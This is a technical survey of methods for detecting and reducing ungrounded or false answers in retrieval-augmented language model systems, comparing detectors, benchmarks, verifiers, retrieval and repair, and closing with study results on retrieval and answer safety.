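Suppose a museum's chatbot answers questions using the museum's web page, which still gives a closing time of 5 p.m. even though the museum began closing at 4 p.m. last week. If the chatbot tells a visitor that the museum closes at 5 p.m., its answer is false but grounded, meaning that the documents the model received support it. If the chatbot adds that the museum has a café, which is true but not mentioned on the page, that statement is ungrounded.

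Most classifiers for factual errors test groundedness because they can do it by comparing two texts. To judge truth, a classifier needs reliable evidence about the world or must rely on what a model learned in training. Researchers call both unsupported and false answers "hallucination", which makes it easy to mistake a groundedness score for a truth score. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) present a groundedness detector from KDDI Research and warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of factual correctness.

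Operators have to decide whether to flag details that may be true but don't appear in the source. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts them as errors, for example when a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention payment. It does so because models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. It also marks these cases separately so that others can count them differently. A bank's support desk would probably want the strict rule, but in a general assistant it would flag a lot of useful information.

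### Checking an answer claim by claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a groundedness checker that uses a general-purpose language model for every judgment:

1. The model splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It doesn't receive the source at this stage, so the source can't influence the wording of the claims.
2. Software cuts the source into overlapping passages of 25 sentences. The model judges whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.
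3. If any passage contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted for now. Otherwise, one supporting passage is enough.
4. The model checks each claim again, this time against the whole source. This can rescue a claim whose evidence is spread over several passages.
5. The system flags the answer if even one claim is contradicted or missing from the source.

For example, a source might say, "The museum is open from Tuesday to Sunday, 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. Entry is free for visitors under 18." A chatbot might answer, "The museum is open every day until 5 p.m. Under-18s get in free, and there is a café." The table lists the answer's four claims, with invented scores for how well the source supports each one.

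| Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open every day | "Tuesday to Sunday" | Contradicted | 0.04 |
| It closes at 5 p.m. | "10 a.m. to 5 p.m." | Supported | 0.97 |
| Under-18s get in free | "free for visitors under 18" | Supported | 0.99 |
| It has a café | None | Not in the source | 0.08 |

The support scores average 0.52, so a system that required an average of 0.5 would accept this answer, while one that used the lowest score would flag it.

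Using the lowest score makes long answers more likely to be wrongly flagged, though. If a classifier wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 45% of fully supported answers that contain 30 claims. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, instead flag an answer when the share of bad fragments exceeds a threshold the operator sets. A few classifier mistakes are then not enough to get a good answer flagged, but a long and otherwise accurate answer about a medicine can pass with one wrong dose.

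### Marking the unsupported words

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents an encoder that scores how likely each token of an answer is to be unsupported. These scores show a reviewer where to look, which a verdict on the whole answer doesn't. The encoder receives the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens. In training, each answer token is labelled as supported or unsupported, and only these tokens count towards the loss. In use, software joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a marked span.

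According to the source in one training example, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model wrote "the highest 75%", and annotators marked only those words. A reviewer given the same marking can check the answer in seconds. RT4CHART marks larger pieces, often whole sentences, but also returns the source text that contradicts them.

LettuceDetect needs much less computation than RT4CHART. Its larger version has 396 million parameters, and Kovács and Recski report speeds of 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. If each judgment in RT4CHART takes one call to a language model, an answer with four claims and a source of 40 sentences needs 12 calls, plus the calls that split the answer into claims.

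LettuceDetect scores an F1 of 79.2% on the RAGTruth test answers at detecting which ones contain unsupported content. Its F1 is only 58.9% at marking the exact characters that are unsupported, so it often flags an answer correctly without marking exactly the words that people marked.

### RAGTruth and its missing labels

Most of these detectors were compared on the RAGTruth dataset, and many were also trained on it. To build it, Niu and colleagues gave source material to six models from 2023 and collected 17,790 answers. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and reviews. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans of text in each answer, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans.

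The annotators found unsupported text in 43% of all answers, but in only 13.7% of GPT-4's (406 of 2,965). *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives GPT-4's rate as 9.3%, which covers only the test portion.

GPT-4's rate also depended heavily on the task, at 5% for questions and 28% for descriptions of businesses. One labelling rule may have contributed to the difference. If the data left a field such as outdoor seating blank and the model wrote that there was none, the annotators counted this as unsupported.

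General-purpose models catch nearly all the marked errors when asked to find them, but they also flag many answers with no marked error. In Kovács and Recski's comparison, GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 98% and a precision of 47%. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 95% recall and 48% precision averaged over the three tasks. Splitting answers into claims raised precision to 53%. Having Gemini turn the source into a database and query it raised precision to 62%, with recall at 89%. That approach depends on the quality of the database, and a manual check found that 15% of the databases had lost some information from the source.

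Some of those false alarms were probably correct, because RAGTruth's annotators missed a lot. Yu and colleagues describe a later project, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently rechecked 408 of the test answers. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then rechecked nearly the whole test portion. A language model's labels differed from the original ones on 1,546 answers, and two of the paper's authors reviewed each of these. The revised labels identified 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported text as the original ones. The table shows how the new labels changed the detectors' scores on whole answers.

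| Labels | LettuceDetect: precision | LettuceDetect: recall | RT4CHART: precision | RT4CHART: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues' labels | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

LettuceDetect's precision rose, which suggests that many of its apparent false alarms had flagged real errors. Its recall fell sharply because it was trained on the original labels and missed many of the errors that the original annotators had missed.

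RT4CHART's lead over LettuceDetect on Yu and colleagues' own labels, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.68, is less impressive than it looks. A language model chose which labels to review, which may favour a detector that also relies on a language model. The new labels also imply that about 59% of the answers are bad, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.74. RT4CHART's F1 of 0.78 on the RAGTruth++ labels, against 0.37 for LettuceDetect, is better evidence because another team made those labels.

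### Detectors that use a model's activations

Several detectors from 2026 use the activations of a language model as it processes the answer. Their developers usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer (or token) scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Rathmayr and colleagues use an "observer", an openly available model with 3 to 14 billion parameters that didn't write the answer. The observer processes the source, question and answer in a single pass, without generating any text. They average its activations at a middle layer over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe turns the average into a probability. Because the observer needs only the text, this method works on answers from models available only through an API, unlike probes that need the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

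On the RAGTruth test answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect. A weighted average of the best probe's scores and LettuceDetect's, slightly favoring the probe, raised the AUROC to 0.924. The probe helped most with summaries, where LettuceDetect is weakest. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observers directly whether any part of an answer was unsupported, AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728. They tried just one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap.

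These figures also partly reflect the detectors' ability to tell weak models from strong ones. The six models' error rates range from 9% to 56%, so a detector that only recognised the weakest model's style would do better than guessing. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated AUROC for each model separately and averaged the results, the combined detector's score fell from 0.924 to 0.896.

CORTEX runs the answer through an open model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each answer token i, it subtracts one set of activations from the other:

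Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents)

If the source gives a closing time of 5 p.m., adding the source should noticeably change the activations at "5 p.m." in the answer, but change them less at "café", which has no basis in the source. A later sentence may depend on the source only through something the answer has already stated, so CORTEX also estimates how much of each token's change came through earlier tokens. A small network turns these numbers into a score for each token. Because people tend to mark whole phrases, a smoothing step then makes the scores of neighbouring tokens more similar.

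On RAGTruth's question-answering part, CORTEX had a token-level AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the open model, and the best of five other methods had 0.89 to 0.91. Furumai and colleagues did not compare CORTEX with LettuceDetect, a simpler encoder. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reported 0.96 for LettuceDetect on the same part of RAGTruth. The two set-ups may differ in details, but CORTEX's lead over the five other methods doesn't show that it beats LettuceDetect.

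RAGognizer puts the detector inside the model that writes the answers. A small network attached to a middle layer scores each token, and training adjusts this network and the main model together to reduce

L = L_text + λ × L_detection

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, L_detection is the penalty for misjudging whether a token is unsupported, and λ is set to 1. After this training, the share of answers that were unsupported fell from 57% to 13% for a Llama 2 model and from 5.6% to 3.6% for a newer Qwen model. Ridder and colleagues measured these rates on the same kind of questions as those in the training set.

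### Do old detectors work on new models?

LettuceDetect and the Grounding Probes were trained on mistakes made by models released in 2023. To test whether a probe works on a model missing from its training data, Rathmayr and colleagues left out one of the six models at a time. AUROC changed by at most about 0.02, but the model left out was always from the same generation as the other five.

Changing the dataset reduces detectors' performance more. Ridder and colleagues built a test set, RAGognize, from facts added to Wikipedia after May 23, 2024. For half of the questions, they withheld the passage needed to answer. The table shows token-level AUROC on three sets of questions. An asterisk means the detector's training data came from the same dataset.

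| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.96* | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| HDM-2 | 0.91* | 0.69 | 0.75* |
| RAGognizer | 0.90 | 0.93* | 0.77 |

LettuceDetect went from nearly perfect on RAGTruth to only moderately better than guessing on RAGognize. The answers in RAGognize came from Llama and Mistral models released in 2023 and 2024, so newer models can't explain the drop. RAGognize also had different questions, and its labels came from Gemini instead of people. RAGognizer also did best on its own kind of data, though its performance fell less on RAGTruth.

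*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area did not generalize to others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always testing a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a detector trained on GPT-4o mini's mathematics to other models' answers and to code. It concludes from the code results that training must cover more kinds of error.

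None of these tests includes answers from a model released in 2026, so they don't show how well the detectors would work on current models. The RAGTruth results give some reason to doubt that they would work well. LettuceDetect's AUROC was 0.77 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.88 on those of the much weaker Mistral 7B. The best Grounding Probe's F1 at the default threshold was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 on each of the two OpenAI models, which made errors in about one answer in ten. As with harmful answers, a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rare.

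### Detecting errors without documents

When there is no source to check an answer against, a detector can test whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. A model should keep giving the same answer if it has learned the fact, but will often change it if it is guessing. SelfCheckGPT (2023) collects several more answers to the same question and checks whether they agree with the original.

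Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used to detect errors in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, turns the disagreement into a number. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "1932" and "It opened in 1932" fall into one group, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Seven answers give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1930, so H is 0.80. If all ten agreed, H would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be 2.3. Rathmayr and colleagues put the cost at five to ten times that of generating a single answer, which makes the method too slow for most live chats.

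A model that is consistently wrong looks certain. If it learned the wrong year from a widely copied mistake, all ten answers will give that year, H will be 0, and sampling more answers won't help.

A probe on the model's activations doesn't need the extra answers because it can score each statement as the model writes it. It may also detect signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. But if a model has learned a falsehood just as it learned true facts, its activations may contain no sign of the error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model can detect errors in other models' answers, but they do worse when the answers come from larger models. This is probably because a larger model states correct facts that the smaller one never learned, and the probe mistakes them for inventions.

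Ridder and colleagues compared 12 detectors on questions about well-known subjects. With no source available, the best detector, a probe, had an AUROC of 0.72, and semantic entropy had 0.62. The sampling methods used only five extra answers per question and might have done better with more. When the prompt contained a source, MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement, reached 0.95 even where the source contradicted what the answering model had learned.

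*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap with questions about pairs of scientists. Llama 3.1 8B could state the separate facts correctly but still get the combined question wrong. Detectors without evidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.66 on these mistakes, while a checker with full profiles of the scientists reached 0.987. The paper notes that the comparison is unequal because only the checker had the facts, but it shows how much the missing evidence matters.

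*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that a detector can't eliminate hallucination, even in principle, because the detector will also meet cases unlike its training data and make mistakes on them. An imperfect detector can still be useful, because comparing a statement with a reliable source can be much easier than recalling the fact.

### Verifiers that choose among answers

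A verifier scores several answers to the same question so that the system can keep the best one. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI developed an early version for school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict that label. For a new problem, the model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest score. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution.

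The gain comes from having more chances to be right. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A perfect verifier would always pick out a correct attempt if there was one. A real verifier sometimes gives a wrong solution the top score, and each extra attempt adds another chance of this. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse.

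A verifier can also succeed where a majority vote fails. Suppose the correct answer is 36, and four of ten solutions give it while the other six give 42. A vote would choose 42, but a verifier that recognises the sound reasoning can choose 36. If all ten give 42, neither method can choose 36, and the system needs a minimum verifier score below which it returns no answer.

Later verifiers check the reasoning as well as the result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier on people's labels for individual steps, so it also penalises a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. It picked a correct solution 78% of the time when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem in a harder mathematics test, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 70% for majority voting. Some newer verifiers are language models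 that write out a check before giving a score, much like the reasoning guards described earlier.

This method suits mathematics because software can label thousands of solutions by comparing final answers, and it suits programming because developers can run tests on each candidate program. A question about a museum's opening hours has no such test, so a verifier needs a trustworthy source or has to rely on what it learned. The user also has to wait for the model to finish all the candidates before the system can choose one to display.

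## Does checking answers improve accuracy more than retrieving documents?

Checking answers usually doesn't improve accuracy more than retrieving documents does. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and adds the results to the model's prompt before it answers, so the model can give correct answers that it couldn't have given from memory. A classifier that checks a finished answer can only pass or block it, so checking produces more correct answers only if the system also retries or repairs the answers the classifier rejects. The two methods address different mistakes, and a product can use both.

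### How retrieval augmentation works

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, describe a typical set-up:

1. **Index.** Software splits the documents into passages and stores them in searchable form. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 20.5 million paragraphs.
2. **Search.** When a question arrives, a program called a retriever ranks the passages. The retriever in this case, BM25, gives a passage a higher score for sharing words with the question, especially rare words. Other retrievers turn the question and the passages into lists of numbers and pick the closest matches, so they can connect "car" with "automobile".
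3. **Insert.** Software puts the top passages into the prompt, here the top five, with an instruction such as to use only these documents.
4. **Answer.** The language model writes its answer. It may still draw on what it learned in training, and An and colleagues found that models often did so despite the instruction.

If a fact changes, the operator can replace a document and leave the model alone.

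### Where retrieval goes wrong

*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three kinds of failure with examples from a small Google model given Wikipedia passages.

The search may find nothing relevant. When asked who sang "Good Morning Good Morning", the system retrieved an entry for "Good Morning Call", and the model answered "The Beatles". This answer counts as wrong because the dataset's accepted answers are film performers such as Gene Kelly and Judy Garland. The Beatles did record a song with that title, so the error is partly due to the ambiguous question.

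The search may also find the wrong document. For a question about the release date of Taylor Swift's first album, which came out in 2006, the search returned a passage about her fifth, and the model gave that album's 2014 release date.

Finally, the model may misread a good document. One passage said that the Tower of Pisa leaned at 5.5 degrees before its restoration and now leans at about 3.99 degrees. The model answered 5.5 when asked for the tower's angle.

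Failed searches were the most common problem in Baek and colleagues' tests. A groundedness classifier would probably catch the mistakes about the album and the tower, but not an error copied from an outdated page.

### How much does retrieval help?

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five downloadable models on 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered without documents, with a document that contained the answer, and with a mixture of useful and distracting documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

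| Model | No documents | Mixed documents | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 5.3 | 30.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.5 | 20.4 | 87.8 |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 4.2 | 28.3 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 9.6 | 33.3 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 3.6 | 24.1 | 82.4 |

The gains are large, partly because the models answered so few questions correctly to begin with. They still got 8% to 18% of the questions wrong with the right document in the prompt, and at least two-thirds wrong with mixed documents. The quality of the documents affected accuracy far more than the choice of model did.

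Commercial tools that retrieve documents also make mistakes. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answer questions from legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, meaning they gave a false answer or cited a source that didn't support their answer. GPT-4 hallucinated more often without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, so current versions may do better.

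Retrieval can lower accuracy. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, list earlier results for ChatGPT on two datasets. On PopQA, which asks for short facts, retrieval raised accuracy from 29.3% to 50.8%. On PubHealth, a set of health claims to mark true or false, it lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 54.7%.

Whether retrieval helps also depends on the collection searched. Baek and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on questions written to be answerable from a database of facts. Adding facts from Wikidata, one such database, raised the F1 score for word overlap with the correct answer from 46 to 49, while adding Wikipedia passages lowered it to 26. An operator should therefore test whether retrieval improves answers to its own questions.

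### Counting the answers that reach the user

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 10% of right ones (all invented figures). If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers the checker catches and *f* the share of right answers it rejects, then:

right answers delivered = a × (1 − f)

wrong answers delivered = (1 − a) × (1 − r)

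The sum of the two is the coverage, the share of questions the user gets an answer to. Here the checker lets through 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so coverage is 69%, and 91% of the delivered answers are right. But the user gets 63 right answers instead of the 70 they would get without the checker. A checker that only withholds answers can't increase the number of right ones, because 1 − f can't exceed 1.

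Now suppose that retrieval raises the model's accuracy to 85%. The table compares the options.

| System | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | No answer | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Checker | 63 | 6 | 31 | 91% |
| Checker with one independent retry | 82.5 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 91% |
| Retrieval | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% |
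| Retrieval and checker | 76.5 | 3 | 20.5 | 96% |

With the checker, 91% of delivered answers are right, compared with 85% for retrieval. But the checker leaves more questions unanswered, so only 63% of all questions get a correct answer, compared with 85% for retrieval. Vendors and researchers use both measures of accuracy, so a buyer should ask how many questions went unanswered.

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer counts as +1, each missing answer as 0 and each wrong answer as −c, the checker scores 63 − 6c and retrieval scores 85 − 15c. The checker therefore scores higher only if c is above about 2.4, which could well be the case for questions about drug doses but probably not for film trivia. Retrieval with the checker added scores 76.5 − 3c, which is higher than retrieval alone if c is above about 0.7.

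These figures assume that retrieval doesn't change the checker's error rates, but it could raise or lower them. The documents give the checker something to compare the answer with, but false answers that come from outdated documents will look well supported.

### Why a second attempt helps less than it seems

In the table's third row, the model tries again on the 31 rejected questions. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the model again gets 70% right and the checker again accepts 90% of those right answers. This adds 19.5 right answers, for a total of 82.5.

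Independence is a generous assumption because the rejected questions are not a random sample. The model got 24 of the 31 wrong the first time, often because it never learned the fact, and trying again doesn't supply it. Suppose the second attempt succeeds on only 20% of those 24 questions and on 90% of the 7 it first got right. The number of right answers delivered then rises from 63 to only 73. The number of wrong answers delivered also rises, from 6 to 10, so only 88% of the delivered answers are right. The checker may also repeat its mistakes and reject the same right answer twice.

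A retry is more promising if something changes between attempts. Baek and colleagues trained a verifier with 250 million parameters to choose among three verdicts: the retrieved passage doesn't help, the passage helps but the answer doesn't follow it, or neither problem applies. In the first case, the system fetches a different passage. In the second, the model writes a new answer from the same passage. If the answer still fails after a set number of attempts (up to three), the system withholds it.

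On a set of real search questions, a 3-billion-parameter model was right 12.9% of the time on its own, 16.9% with retrieval, and 63.2% with retrieval and the verifier. The last figure isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out answers the system withheld, so a system could score 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the rest. The result shows that the verifier could sort good answers from bad, but not how many more questions the system answered correctly.

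### Retrieving first or correcting afterwards

Li and Flanigan (2024) make the most direct comparison in *RAC* (Retrieval Augmented Correction). In their method, the model first writes an answer without retrieved documents. The system then splits the answer into single statements, corrects each one using retrieved documents and revises the answer. They compared this with ordinary retrieval, which supplies the documents before the model writes, and with a combination of the two.

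The table gives results for short biographies. The score is the percentage of a biography's statements that a language model rated as supported by the person's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Alone | Corrected afterwards | Retrieval first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

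For all four models, retrieving documents before answering improved accuracy more than correcting the answer afterward. Doing both added only 0.3 to 1.3 points over retrieval alone. Both methods used retrieved documents, so they differed mainly in when the system used them. A correction step without documents might well have done worse.

Li and Flanigan also replaced the search results with the reference documents for each person. GPT-3.5's score rose from 93.4 to 97.6 when it received the documents before writing, but only from 88.2 to 88.4 when a correction step used them afterwards. They read some of the corrected answers and found that the false statements were gone but information was still missing. This suggests that the order matters because a model that starts with the documents can use them to choose what to write about, whereas a correction step is limited to the statements already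 in the answer.

The results were different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 2 scored 60.7% alone, 63.4% with retrieval and 77.8% with correction. Correction also beat retrieval for Llama 3 and Mistral, and retrieval lowered Mistral's score from 67.7% to 63.2%. Only GPT-3.5 scored higher with retrieval than with correction.

These results are weaker evidence than the biographies. The scoring software compares each answer's wording with lists of right and wrong answers, so a revision can gain points through its phrasing. The two Llama models also have identical scores on all three versions of the measure when they answer without documents, which suggests a copying error. Still, the results show that retrieving first isn't always better.

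When Llama 2 wrote biographies using documents and then revised every statement, its score fell from 90.2 to 81.4. When it first checked which statements were false and corrected only those, its score rose slightly to 90.7. For biographies written without documents, Llama 2 scored 79.8 when it corrected everything but only 50.4 when it checked first, because it missed most of its own errors.

### Checking the documents before the answer

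A classifier can also judge the retrieved documents, so the system can fix a bad search before the model writes anything. In Corrective RAG, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, a classifier with 770 million parameters scores how relevant each document is to the question, from −1 to 1. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the thresholds for PopQA as 0.59 and −0.99. The system then does one of three things:

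- If at least one document scores above 0.59, it keeps the documents and cuts out irrelevant parts.
- If every document scores below −0.99, it discards them all and searches the web.
- Otherwise, it combines the trimmed documents with web results.

With a Llama 2 model trained to use documents, accuracy on PopQA rose from 52.8% with ordinary retrieval to 59.8%, and accuracy on the PubHealth claims rose from 39.0% to 75.6%. Adding web results to the ordinary system raised its PopQA accuracy to only 53.8%, so web access alone doesn't explain the gain.

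Trimming the documents seems to matter most. Without it, accuracy on PopQA fell by 5.6 points, while removing any one of the three actions lowered it by 1.5 points or less. The classifier judged the search results correctly 84% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. A small model trained for this job can therefore beat a much larger general-purpose one.

### Deciding when the documents are good enough

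A document can be relevant without settling the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 examples.

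On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. Ideally, a model without enough information would decline to answer, but retrieval made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the drop is welcome, because the documents let the models answer more questions correctly. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

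Refusing to answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient would discard many right answers, because leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes they could answer without the text, and sometimes it supplied the one piece of information they lacked.

Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether it is right:

score = σ(w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency + b)

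Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and σ is the sigmoid function from earlier. Software fits the weights to examples with known outcomes. The system declines to answer if the score falls below a threshold, which the operator can set high for medical questions and low for questions where a wrong guess does little harm.

Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this method raised the share of delivered answers that were right by 2% to 10%. For Gemini on HotpotQA, another set of questions that often require several facts, the gain was more than five points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. The small model Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of the questions right, which left few good answers to select.

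Like the checker in the example, this method chooses among the answers the model already gives. Joren and colleagues also trained models to write "I don't know". The trained models often gave more right answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

### Repairing a flagged answer

When an answer is mostly right, the system can repair the wrong part instead of withholding the whole answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repair methods on answers from RAGTruth.

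The detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model with 32 billion parameters estimated the probability that the source supports each one. There were three methods for repairing claims that scored below 0.5. The first deletes them. The second tries to replace each claim with a passage from the source and deletes the claim if the replacement fails a check. The third has a model rewrite the claim and falls back on the second method if the rewrite fails.

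One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while the rewrite kept "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported. The table shows how far the share of bad answers fell, in percentage points.

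| Repair | Claims kept | Fall, Qwen as judge | Fall, Llama as judge | Fall, Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace, or else delete | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite, or else replace or delete | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content, and rewriting kept the most text. All three judges ranked the methods in this order, but their estimates of the size of the effect varied widely. Gemma labeled more than 94% of the answers bad whatever the system did to them, so its labels could show little improvement.

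The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916 flagged, in which annotators had found nothing wrong. Where the researchers could match claims to the annotators' marks, only 40% of the claims selected for repair overlapped with text marked as unsupported. Some of the other edits may have been justified, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. But nobody rated whether the repaired answers were still useful, and keeping more text isn't always better. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu, which counted as text kept.

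An operator that repairs answers should have people compare the originals with the repaired versions, because without this comparison the easiest way to improve the score is to delete most of the answer.

### Cost, delay and upkeep

Retrieval adds a search before the model can start writing, and the retrieved passages make the prompt longer. The user can then read the answer as the model writes it. A check on the whole answer can't start until the model has finished writing, and repairing the answer adds more time.

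The overhead of a check depends mostly on the checker's size and what happens after a rejection. Baek and colleagues' small verifier writes only one token and added 3% to 10.5% to the work of retrieving and answering. Each retry takes about as much work as the first attempt, and 38% of the questions in one dataset needed one. Yan and colleagues' check on the documents raised the average time per question from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds, excluding search time.

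Correcting an answer statement by statement is much slower than ordinary retrieval. Li and Flanigan's system took 3.9 times as long, and EVER, an earlier method that searches several times for every sentence, took 98 to 150 times as long. EVER scored higher when GPT-3.5 wrote biographies from memory, with 93.3 against 88.2, but ordinary retrieval scored 93.4.

The two methods also need different maintenance. With retrieval, someone has to remove outdated pages, resolve contradictions and add documents on subjects that users ask about. A checker needs new labelled answers whenever the main model or the questions change. A groundedness checker also needs the documents, so its operator has to maintain them too.

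### Retrieval can make answers less safe

An operator might expect a model that answers from a reputable source to be safer than one that answers from memory, although retrieval isn't designed to prevent toxic or dangerous answers. An and colleagues tested this expectation by asking eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia paragraphs, and classifying the answers with Llama Guard 2.

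Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Unsafe documents can explain only part of the increase, because just 5.3% of the searches returned one. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
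|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma, 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Some models used harmless information in harmful ways. One model took a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS and produced advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their own knowledge. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. Gemma's low figure is misleading because the model was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

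The 2026 follow-up only partly confirms this. To separate the effect of a harmful document from that of a long prompt, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves instead of running a search. They asked their five models 346 harmful questions and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three guard models flagged it.

Every model gave the most unsafe answers when one of the documents contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked that information, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 clearly less safe. Documents on unrelated subjects made all five models safer, so a longer prompt alone doesn't seem to make them less safe.

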